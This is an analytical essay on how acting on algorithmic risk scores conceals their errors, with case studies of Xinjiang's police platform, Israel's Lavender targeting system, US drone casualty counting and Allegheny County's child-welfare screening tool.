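# Self-confirming scoring systems: when acting on a risk score hides its errors

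## How acting on a risk score removes the evidence that could refute it

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is for a particular person, such as committing an offence, defaulting on a loan, cheating a benefits office or dying in intensive care. Judges, doctors, lenders and officials use these scores to decide whom to detain, treat, refuse or investigate. Over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk tools in decisions before trial, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

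If a court detains everyone with a high score, for example, nobody finds out what those people would have done if released, so there is no way to tell afterwards which of their scores were wrong.

### An invented agency

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people for the chance that they will commit a violent offence within a year. It detains the 500 people whose scores pass a fixed cut-off and leaves the other 9,500 free. By the end of the year, 19 of the 9,500 (0.2%) have committed a violent offence. None of the 500 has, because they were in detention all year.

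How many of the 500 would have offended if the agency had left them alone? Here are three possible answers, with the records that would result in each case.

| Detained people who would have offended | Detained people who would not have | Recorded offences, 500 detained | Recorded offences, 9,500 left free | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 0 | 19 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 475 | 0 | 19 | 5% |
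| 300 | 200 | 0 | 19 | 60% |

The agency has only the two columns of recorded offences, and these would be the same whether the detained people were 300 times as dangerous as the people left free or no more dangerous at all. In the second case, the agency would have done just as well by detaining people at random. Studying the same files more carefully would not show which is true. *Hidden Tails* (2026) states the general result that selective observation leaves a range of risks compatible with the available outcomes.

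### Terms

The *threshold* is the cut-off score, and a *flag* is the label the system gives to anyone whose score passes it. *Removal* means any action on a flagged person that prevents others from observing the predicted outcome, such as detention, killing, refusal or the withdrawal of treatment.

The *untreated outcome* is what the person would have done or undergone if nobody had acted on the flag. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can be missing. Sometimes the fact exists but nobody has checked it, as when a patient who may have a disease is never tested. In other cases the fact never exists, as with the repayment of a loan that the bank never made. Detention is like the loan, because the year the person would have had outside detention never happens.

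A *false positive* is a flagged person who would not have had the predicted outcome if untreated. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who would have had that outcome if untreated; if 25 of the 500 would have offended, it is 5%. *Recall* is the share of all would-be offenders whom the system flags. In that case there are 44 would-be offenders, the 25 in cells and the 19 the agency missed, so recall is 25 out of 44, or 57%. The *base rate* is the share of the whole scored population who would have the predicted outcome if untreated, here 44 in 10,000. All three figures depend on how many of the 500 would have offended, which the agency cannot see.

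The events that people most want to predict tend to be rare, so even a fairly accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (von Hirsch, 1972) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Albert Rosen, in which 40 of 12,000 imaginary mental patients will kill themselves. A test that sorts 75% of each group correctly finds 30 of the 40 but also flags 2,990 other patients, so only about one flag in a hundred is right. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false positives but miss more of the suicides. One finds 24 of the 40 and wrongly flags 1,196 patients, while a much stricter one finds a single patient and wrongly flags 60. Rosen could count the false positives only because the example specified every patient's outcome. If a hospital had put all 3,020 flagged patients under constant watch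 and none had killed themselves, its staff could not have told which 30 would have done so without the watch.

Data with this kind of gap have *selective labels*, meaning that they contain the outcome only for people who received one of the possible decisions. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), the statistician Alexander D'Amour recalls finding the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, the company could learn from the repayment record who was right. When the officer had refused an applicant whom the software would have approved, there was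 no loan and so no repayment record. D'Amour adds that a lender loses money on a bad loan and sees the loss, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant without the lender ever hearing of it.

The observation is much older than the term. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, argued in The New York Review of Books in March 1969 that preventive detention "always seems to be working well, even when it is performing dismally". Three years later, von Hirsch wrote that any such system "conceals erroneous confinements, while revealing erroneous releases". Both expected this imbalance to lead to more detention, because all the known mistakes would be mistakes of leniency. A judge hears about every released defendant who goes on to commit a violent crime, often from a newspaper, but almost never learns that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

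### Four mechanisms

Pretrial detention is only one way that acting on a score can spoil the evidence about its accuracy. It is useful to distinguish four mechanisms, though a single system can combine several.

- Nobody observes the outcome. A judge detains a defendant who would have harmed no one, and the defendant gets no chance to show it.
- The action causes the outcome. Doctors predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and withdraw life support, and the patient dies.
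- Officials record their own decision as the outcome. A benefits office flags a claimant, a caseworker who has seen the flag rules the claim fraudulent, and the ruling enters the database as a case of fraud.
- Past flags become training data. A lender refuses everyone below a certain score, then builds its next model from the customers it accepted.

A detained person's file cannot show what that person would have done if free, though an alert auditor can at least notice the gap. This is true, for instance, of people in the Chinese region of Xinjiang whom police detained after a data platform flagged them.

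In the coma case, the patient does die, as forecast. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) uses this case as its standard example. The death is more misleading than a missing outcome because the record looks complete, and anyone who compares predictions with results will count the forecast as correct.

A fraud ruling is an opinion recorded as if it were a fact. This makes it a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. Arrests are a familiar example, since courts want to know about offending but police records contain arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2024) cites research showing that the gap between true and proxy labels is not random. When the proxy is an official decision and the official has seen the flag, agreement between flag and outcome may mean only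 that the official followed the flag.

Retraining can carry any of these errors forward. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. The hospital then retrains the model on those deaths, and the estimate falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but no patient of this kind has received it, so the new data contain no evidence of the improvement.

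One round of retraining on accepted cases alone can put a model as far from the correct one as its permitted range allows. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this using a toy population in which every applicant would turn out well. The model accepts one type of applicant, a tenth of the total, and rejects the rest. All the accepted applicants do well, so retraining raises that type's score as high as it can go. In the toy model, raising one type's score lowers the other's, so the rejected nine-tenths get the lowest possible scores even though they would also have done well.

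### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and untested

Writers on this subject often use "self-fulfilling prophecy" for every case in which acting on a score hides its errors, which obscures an important limit in the original definition. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the phrase, and *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) applies it only to "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a way that "makes the originally false conception come true". In Merton's example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the week the bank is insolvent. The prophet can then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

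Suppose the agency wrongly believes that someone will commit a violent offence and detains them. The person commits no offence, and the belief remains false, but the agency has lost the chance to find that out. Biggs's (2011) *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if reality changes to fit the belief and a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The bank's failure meets this test because the bank would have survived if its depositors had trusted it. The harmless detainee's case does not, since there would have been no offence whatever the agency believed.

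Merton's definition may not cover the coma patient. If the patient would have recovered, the forecast was false and the doctors made it true, as in Merton's bank. If the patient would have died anyway, the forecast was true from the beginning, and the definition does not apply. The philosopher Mayli Mertens thinks this definition is too narrow. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024), she calls the first kind of forecast "transformative" and the second "operative", and counts both as self-fulfilling because it may be impossible to tell afterwards which one occurred. That seems right for the purpose of checking a forecast. In this wider sense, a *self-fulfilling prediction* is one that leads to an action which brings about the predicted outcome, even if that outcome would have happened anyway. As with the untested flag, there is never an error signal.

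A *self-defeating prediction* leads to an action that prevents the predicted outcome, so a correct warning looks false. Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hospital alarm that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. The staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and anyone who checks the alarm against the outcome counts it as an error. A good alarm paired with an effective treatment can therefore seem less accurate each year the hospital uses it.

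Suppose 25 of the agency's 500 detainees would have offended if they had not been detained. Then 25 of the predictions were self-defeating, because detention prevented the offences, and the other 475 were simply wrong. All 500 files record no offence, so a hostile auditor could count 500 false alarms and the director could count 500 prevented crimes, without evidence for either count.

### Less crime is not the same as accurate flags

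The low offence rate among the 9,500 people the agency did not flag, and so left free, does not show that it was right about the people it flagged, though defenders of such a system usually cite figures like this. When the base rate is low, almost any large group will offend rarely, even one picked by lottery. In Rosen's example, with the test that finds 30 of the 40 suicides, only about one in 900 unflagged patients dies by suicide, yet 99 in 100 flags are wrong.

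Dershowitz reported real figures that point the same way, from a study of two trial judges in the District of Columbia. The strict judge detained 144 of 285 defendants (51%), and the lenient one detained 46 of 226 (20%). Among those released, 12 of the strict judge's 141 defendants faced a new charge while awaiting trial (8.5%), compared with 16 of the lenient judge's 180 (8.9%). Dershowitz concluded that the strict judge had confined almost a hundred extra people to prevent about four crimes. This estimate is rough because it ignores the difference in caseload size, and the judges may have seen different kinds of defendants. Still, the rates of new charges among released defendants hardly differed, even though the strict judge detained a much larger share.

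The other figure, a fall in total offences, is better evidence, but of prevention rather than accurate prediction. Von Hirsch separated predicting individual conduct from prevention "in the collective sense". Locking up all convicted robbers for a fixed term prevents some robberies, even though nobody has tried to forecast what any particular robber would do. In the example of the invented agency, 44 of the 10,000 people would offend once each if nobody were detained. Detaining the 500 flagged people cuts the number of offences to 19. Detaining 5,000 people chosen by lottery would cut it to about 22, although a lottery has no predictive skill.

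The agency could work out the precision of its flags from the fall in offences only if it had a reliable count of what would have happened without the detentions, and if nothing else had changed. These conditions are hard to meet. Liu and colleagues note how difficult it is to separate the effect of risk tools on jail populations from that of the wider reforms introduced with them. Even if the agency met both conditions, it might not welcome the result. A fall from 44 offences to 19 is a 57% drop, which would look like a success, but it also means that 475 of the 500 detainees would not have offended.

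Someone might accept that trade if the offences were terrible enough and the detention short. They would have to argue openly about how many harmless people a society may confine to prevent one crime, and acknowledge the 475. The crime figures do not show that the agency detained the right people.

An accurate model can also fail to benefit patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy and reserves it for the patients with the longest predicted survival. The centre's model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients it would have helped now die earlier than before, which widens the survival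 gap between patients with fast-growing tumours and those with slower-growing ones. As a result, the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as it did before the centre began to use it.

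## Reports from systems whose flagged people were detained or killed

Governments have used flags to decide whom to detain or bomb, and they rarely publish anything about how often those flags are wrong. Outsiders have had to work from leaked documents, accounts from anonymous officers and official denials. Enough evidence is available to examine three programmes: a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, an Israeli military system called Lavender, and the method by which the United States reportedly counted the people its drones had killed. This section examines what evidence officials in each programme would have needed before deciding that a flag was a mistake.

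### A police platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police data system that gathers records on the residents of Xinjiang and sends officials the names of people to investigate. According to Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018), the platform collects data from road checkpoints, cameras (some with facial recognition), and devices that pick up the identifying numbers of nearby phones. It also draws on health, banking, family-planning and legal records. Officials visit people at home, in some cases every day, and enter anything that seems unusual to them. One resident said officials would report a large collection of books unless the owner had a ready explanation, such as being a teacher.

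Some flags came from trivial facts. In August 2017 a team of visiting officials wrote that the platform had flagged villagers who had stopped paying their phone bills for no reason. A businessman in Urumqi, the regional capital, had to state on a form for the platform how many times a day he prayed, whether he had been to any of 26 listed countries, and whether the platform had already flagged him. An old flag could therefore help justify a new one, although the form does not show how much it counted.

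Human Rights Watch (2019) later reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officers to the platform and learned which kinds of people and behaviour officers had to look for. In Human Rights Watch's summary, the platform flags anyone it classifies as "potentially threatening". Unlike a prediction that someone will commit a violent offence within a year, this label specifies no act or date, so nothing a flagged person did or failed to do could clearly contradict it.

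Officers could still withdraw a flag, at least in principle. A police researcher who worked on a data platform in one Xinjiang county in 2016 gave the example of someone who usually buys 5 kilos of chemical fertiliser and suddenly buys 15. Officers visit, and if they find an innocent use, they record it and lower the alert level.

A leaked report gives some idea of how often visits ended that way. It is No. 14 of the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) and covers the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform notified local governments there of 24,412 suspicious people. The bulletin lists what officials had done about them by the end of the week.

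| What officials did | People | Share of those notified |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 2.9% |
| Unaccounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The bulletin has no row for the last group. Its four categories add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 of the 24,412 people unaccounted for. In the English translation, the prefecture totals add up to 24,612 instead of 24,412, so there are errors somewhere, but they are too small to change the overall pattern.

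"Education and training" meant the camps that Human Rights Watch calls political education centres, which held people indefinitely without charge or trial. Within a week, officials had locked up two-thirds of the people the platform named and listed more than a fifth as people they could not yet detain. No category covers people whom officers visited and cleared. If officers cleared all 419 people missing from the categories, they cleared fewer than one in fifty of those named.

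The same table doesn't independently confirm the flags, though a manager could read it as a 98% confirmation rate. The officers were acting on the platform's list, so their decision to detain someone was not independent of the flag, just as a fraud ruling isn't when the caseworker has seen the flag.

The bulletin does demand feedback, and a great deal of it. A handwritten note on the copy, signed by the senior official Zhu Hailun, tells local leaders to step up the checks and report the results. The command lists six problems with the work so far:

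- people who had moved away
- phones registered under false names
- people using someone else's identity papers
- dead people whose papers were still in use
- public officials and students, who were awkward to handle
- people whom nobody could trace at all

All six are difficulties in finding or processing a person. None is that the platform had pointed at somebody harmless.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's command treated a name that matched no living resident as a sign of greater danger, where an engineer might suspect bad data, and called people who were hard to check "risks within risks". Somebody who uses a dead man's papers may well be hiding something, but as a general rule the command's approach means that suspicion rises whether a check fails or succeeds. Even a public official with whom the checkers found no problem had to settle matters with their employer and write a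 guarantee. Officers had to enter the names of "unreliable" people into the platform, which would then monitor for them. They also had to preserve evidence of crimes for the prosecutors, but the bulletin contains no instruction to preserve evidence that a flag was mistaken.

The Chinese government's public case for the campaign is based on the absence of attacks. The State Council Information Office's 2019 white paper, *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang*, describes thousands of attacks from 1990 to the end of 2016, then a prevention programme that included the training centres, then "more than two years" without any violent or terrorist activity. It does not mention the platform.

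The attacks were real, and one in an Urumqi market in May 2014 killed 39 people. Mass detention may have stopped others, but detaining enough people at random would have done so too, so a drop in attacks would tell us very little about how well the platform selected people. The white paper also credits new jobs, schooling and legal education, all introduced in the same years. It lists six attacks for 2014, one for 2015 and one for 2016, while the first procurement notices for the platform date from August 2016. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that the decline began before the platform was running.

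In its white paper, China's State Council Information Office reports 12,995 arrests of terrorists across the whole region since 2014. According to the bulletin, officials in four prefectures sent more people than that to the camps in a single week. The official explanation is that the trainees had taken part in terrorist or extremist activity too minor to prosecute, or had confessed and shown remorse, or had served sentences for such crimes and still seemed dangerous. On that account, nearly every trainee had already done something, so few could have been flagged by mistake. It is difficult to see where the villagers with the unpaid phone bills would fit. To advertise the platform's results, the police publicised two cases, a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction.

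The best evidence about individual detainees comes from Aksu prefecture. Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 people held there. According to Radio Free Asia's *China: Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention*, the broadcaster's Uyghur Service had passed the list on in late 2018. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform "apparently flagged" these people for legal behaviour, and that officials then evaluated them and sent them to the camps. DW's *Uighur detentions 'turbocharged' by technology* (2020) was less careful. It opened by reporting that a computer program had selected thousands of people for arrest, omitting both the uncertainty about the flagging and the role of officials.

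The Aksu list is strong evidence about the grounds for detention. It contains only detainees, so it does not show how many flagged people officers let go. The legality of someone's past conduct is an excellent reason not to imprison them, but it does not establish what they would have done next. A defender of the platform could reply that its purpose was to act before any crime, and nothing in the list would refute that.

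### Lavender in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with its sister outlet Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had all worked with AI targeting in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, meaning a member of the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on known members, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar features. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people as possible targets.

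The officers said that for junior militants, the army treated the mark almost as an order. A senior officer whom the report calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The air force then bombed the man's home, usually at night, with permission to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with him.

Membership of an armed group is a fact about the present, unlike a crime that a detainee might have committed if released. Analysts can try to establish it before a strike, and killing the person does not destroy all the evidence. Lavender's flags should therefore have been easier to check than most, and the officers say the army did check some. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found the system 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without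 looking at the underlying intelligence.

Drawing the sample at random was good practice, and the Xinjiang bulletin describes nothing similar. A sample of 300 was also reasonably large, since chance would typically shift a result of 90% by no more than three or four points either way. It is less clear what the staff compared the flags with. +972 Magazine reports only that they checked "manually", presumably by reading the army's intelligence on each person. If that intelligence came from the same phones and contacts as the score, the analyst and the software would both misidentify a man who had taken over a militant's old handset. The sample also included only people Lavender had marked, so the analysts presumably knew how it had classified each of them.

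The 90% is best read as how often analysts agreed with the software. Precision could have been lower if both made the same mistakes, or higher if the analysts rejected some real members for lack of proof.

It is also unclear what they were agreeing about. In one passage of the investigation, the 90% refers to identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so a traffic policeman on its payroll could count as a correct flag by the first standard and an error by the second. A source who had worked with the data-science team said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the system partly on data about employees of the Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. If the analysts used the same loose definition, they would have approved the errors it caused.

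Even a perfect check would have applied only to the threshold in use that day. B. said that when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that whenever the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine began to flag police and civil defence staff. Lower scores mark people the software rates as less likely to be militants, so precision should fall as the list grows. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, published an analysis that takes 10% as the error rate and infers that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700, but that figure assumes that the analysts who did the check were right and that the threshold did not change afterwards. The true number could be much larger or smaller.

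The last chance to discover a mistake came after the strike. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target was dead and who had died with him, partly by listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls. The later part of the investigation, which Green Social Thought republished, reports that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. "You don't know exactly how many you killed, and who you killed," said one officer, who received a report that the building had blown up and then moved on to the next target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. B. told the reporters that the machine "has proven itself", but without these checks its mistakes would probably not have come to light.

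The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) wrote that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. IDF (2024), a fuller reply that the military updated in October 2026, says that an analyst must independently examine every proposed target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says that inclusion in the database is never sufficient. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who also say such tools are used at "a very preliminary" stage of targeting.

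The military and the officers might both be telling the truth about human review, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Their accounts of whether software scored people contradict each other, but some evidence on that question does not depend on anonymous officers. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the colonel who headed the data-science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence corps. The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said, before stressing that humans make the decisions. +972 does not report that the lecture named Lavender, but the army evidently had a tool that did more than store and cross-reference files.

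In August 2025 the two outlets and the Guardian reported on a different Israeli database, which records militants and their deaths. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* gives the database's totals as of May that year. Military intelligence had listed 47,653 people as active in the two armed wings and believed about 8,900 of them were dead, including 7,330 whose deaths it considered certain. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If all 8,900 are in that count, named fighters made up 17% of the dead and everyone else 83%.

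The calculation could overstate or understate the civilian share. Intelligence sources said the database omits fighters nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the Health Ministry has probably missed many deaths, and counting them would raise the civilian share. The army did not dispute the figures in its first reply. In a second reply three weeks later, it called them incorrect but gave no others.

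The 83% figure is not an error rate for Lavender. The 53,000 dead include people who died in ground fighting and in strikes unrelated to Lavender, and strikes on homes also killed people around the target. If every flag had been correct and each strike had killed one militant and five relatives or neighbours, 83% of the dead would still be civilians. With 15 civilians killed per militant, the share would be 94%.

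The database is more informative about how the army had been counting militant deaths. Late in 2024 its Southern Command estimated that about 17,000 militants were dead, without a list of names. An official security source said that such totals relied largely on commanders' field reports. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," an intelligence source told the reporters. A battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer in the battalion testified that all but two had been unarmed. During the war the commander of Unit 8200 sent subordinates a daily graph of militants killed, known as the "war dashboard". The later database links each death it treats as certain to a specific piece of intelligence, and its total is about half the earlier estimate. Unidentified fighters will account for some of the gap, but probably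 not all of it.

The 47,653 names could also be used to test Lavender. According to +972 Magazine's sources, they come from the armed groups' own internal documents, which would make them at least partly independent of phone records. Someone with both lists could count how many of the 37,000 people Lavender marked are among the 47,653. The test would be imperfect, because the reporters could not verify the documents and a missing name does not prove that a person was a civilian. The reporters could not run it themselves because they received only the totals.

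### Counting the dead after American drone strikes

American officials reportedly filled in the missing outcome when they counted civilian deaths from drone strikes. According to *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times article citing several administration officials, the government in effect counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death.

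There was no score here, and the care taken over targets varied. Officials debated some named suspects in weekly video conferences, and approval could take five or six sessions. In other cases the United States did not know whom it was attacking. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, connects the counting rule with "signature strikes" on unnamed people. It adds that US military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and that in parts of Afghanistan soldiers applied a similar label to any male between 15 and 70.

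Suppose a missile aimed at one suspect kills seven men in a truck. Under the reported rule, the record would show seven combatants and no civilians, even if the other six were labourers who had asked for a lift. To correct it, someone would have to find proof that a dead man in a remote district was innocent, and the agency that fired the missile has little reason to look for it. The rule doesn't cover women and children, so a strike that killed them could still add to the civilian count.

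The resulting figures were low. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2011 that a year of strikes had killed no non-combatants, and another senior official put the civilian toll in Pakistan under Obama in "single digits". ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, contrasted this with independent estimates that ran from the high double digits for Pakistan alone to the high triple digits with Yemen and Somalia included. The senior official replied that the independent counts relied on militants' propaganda. Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they did not believe the government's number. A serving official said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

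Defenders of the method called it simple logic. They argued that Al-Qaeda was secretive and paranoid, and that innocent neighbours do not ride towards the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. The share of militants among men found with a senior operative may well have been high, so the argument reasonably supports an estimate, perhaps that five of the seven men in the truck were militants. The rule instead treats a probability for the group as a certainty about each member, so the two likely civilians are counted as militants.

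The rule's scope is uncertain. The White House declined to comment on the record to ProPublica, but an anonymous official confirmed a narrower version, in which the government assumes that all fighting-age men in a house are involved if it knows that people there are making explosives or plotting an attack. ProPublica could not establish whether the rule applied to every covert strike or only to the CIA's. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, reported that the rule was thought to date back to the Bush administration.

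A year later, in 2013, the Obama administration published *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, a summary of its rules for strikes outside war zones. A footnote rejects the idea that all military-aged males near a target are "deemed to be combatants". Airwars thought this might mark a major change of policy, but it might equally be a denial that the rule had ever existed in the form reported. The document sets out whom the United States may attack but does not explain how officials classify the dead. It also requires "near certainty" that a strike will not injure or kill non-combatants, and checking whether past strikes met that standard would require knowing how officials decided who had been a non-combatant.

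### Leaked papers and unnamed witnesses

Leaked papers are good evidence of what officials ordered and what they chose to count. The Xinjiang bulletin was written for colleagues and complains of neglected checks and "mediocre handling", which is not how people write for foreign readers. But county officials who must report results to their superiors within the week have a reason to inflate them, much as Israeli commanders had when success was measured by the number of dead militants. The bulletin also covers only one week in four prefectures, during a drive to intensify the checks, and other weeks may have looked different.

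Anonymous officers are most credible when they describe their own routine, especially when the description reflects badly on them. B. trusted Lavender but still described the human contribution as a "stamp of approval". The officers are less reliable on dates and totals. E. said that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two, but according to the investigation, the army did not approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks in. If E. is right, Lavender may have led to fewer of those strikes than the headline suggests. Coverage in several newspapers adds little corroboration. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared the accounts with the Guardian, so both publications relied on the same six people.

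Witnesses cannot report errors that nobody checked for. An officer who never learned who was in a house cannot say how many of the people killed there were militants, even if the officer is honest and many colleagues agree. Further leaks of this kind would have the same limit unless they included the names of flagged people and an independent record of who they were. Captured membership rolls might provide that record for people who were killed. Checking a forecast that led to someone's detention would require releasing the person and tracking what they did, which has happened a few times, usually because a court insisted.

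## Administrative records in which an official decision serves as the true answer

County and city governments have published far more about their scoring systems than armies or secret police have, including evaluations and the results of a failed trial. They also record an outcome for most of the people they act on, but that outcome is often another official decision, like the benefits office's fraud ruling. For instance, a child-protection agency wants to know whether a child will come to harm, but its database shows whether a court removed the child from home. This kind of proxy label is a *decision recorded as outcome*.

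A model trained on officials' decisions learns to predict what officials will decide. If some of those decisions are wrong, testing the model against them counts the mistakes as correct answers. Finding the mistakes requires evidence that the officials did not produce.

| System | What officials want to know | What the label records | Who else might know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child will come to serious harm | A court-ordered removal from home | Hospitals |
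| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Whether a welfare application is wrong | City staff's view that it deserved investigation | Banks, or staff who look again |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Whether a claimant cheated | A finding of fraud | Employers, appeal judges |
| Crime forecasts, Oakland | Where drug crimes happen | Drug crimes known to police | Health surveys |
| Extra-care programme, US hospital | How ill a patient is | What the patient's care cost | Laboratories |

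The last two labels also reflect decisions, though less obviously. Police choose where to look for drugs, and a patient's costs depend on what care the patient gets.

### Predicting a child's removal from home

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate any report of child abuse or severe neglect. For other reports of neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate, using a score from 1 to 20 that the tool calculates from household records such as earlier reports, jail stays and juvenile probation.

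Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the second version of a score that ranks children by the chance that a court will order them out of their home within two years. They developed the model on the 45,801 records where the county had investigated, out of 82,211 records of children named in reports from 2010 to 2014. The first version had also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but they dropped that target, partly because a custody dispute can produce repeated calls about the same issue.

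Some children are in danger but are not removed, because the right response is to help the family and leave the child at home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found cases that call screeners treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not. They proposed training on the screeners' decisions wherever screeners reliably agree. This would capture some of the cases that removal misses, but it relies on another official decision, and they acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a prejudice. A court may also remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a high risk score for that child will then be counted as correct.

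A high score could also make removal more likely. Suppose two groups of 100 families have equally safe homes, and one in ten investigations of such homes leads to a child's removal. The first group has scores of 19, so screeners send investigators to 90 of the families, and nine lose a child. The second group has scores of 9, so screeners send investigators to 40, and four lose a child. The county's records would show more than twice as many removals among the high scorers, even though their homes were no more dangerous.

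The county's rules push in this direction. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, notes that the county's guidelines strongly encouraged investigating the highest-scoring cases. Under the second version, a score of 18 or more in a household with a young enough child made investigation the default, and a supervisor who disagreed had to explain why in writing. About 24% of all reports met these criteria.

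Vaithianathan and colleagues avoided the simplest form of the problem by counting removals only among investigated families. In the example, that gives 10% for both groups. But this doesn't remove the effect of later calls. If a neighbour phones again after six months, the high-scoring family is more likely to get a second visit, and each visit is another chance to find grounds for removal within the two years. Earlier reports also feed into later scores, even if investigators didn't substantiate them. Leaving out uninvestigated families also brings back selective labels, because the low scorers left in the data are those a screener found worrying enough to investigate anyway.

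*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, asks how anyone can count the tool's errors when it predicts the agency's actions and also informs them, "creating a feedback loop". But the developers followed outcomes for the second version only until 31 July 2016, and the county started using the tool the next month, so its scores cannot have inflated the accuracy they reported. The objection does apply to any version that the county trains or tests on later removals. Human judgement could have created a similar loop before 2016, since screeners already had access to many of the same records.

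The loop's strength now depends on how closely people follow the score. Studies summarised by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) found that after the tool's introduction, screeners investigated more of the high-scoring families and fewer of the low-scoring ones, so the first step of the loop does happen. But supervisors overrode about a quarter of the supposedly mandatory investigations. When a fault made the software display some wrong scores during the first year, screeners' decisions were closer to the scores it should have shown than to the ones they saw. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), a study of caseworkers' conversations, similarly found that they ignored middling scores, discussed extreme ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score.

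### The developers' reply and the hospital test

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) addresses the objection that the tool "just" predicts the system's own decisions. The county answers that a judge decides on removal, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is a fair point about individual removals, since a judge can refuse one that the evidence does not support. But judges rule only on the cases the county brings, largely on evidence its investigators have gathered, so they cannot correct for the families nobody investigated.

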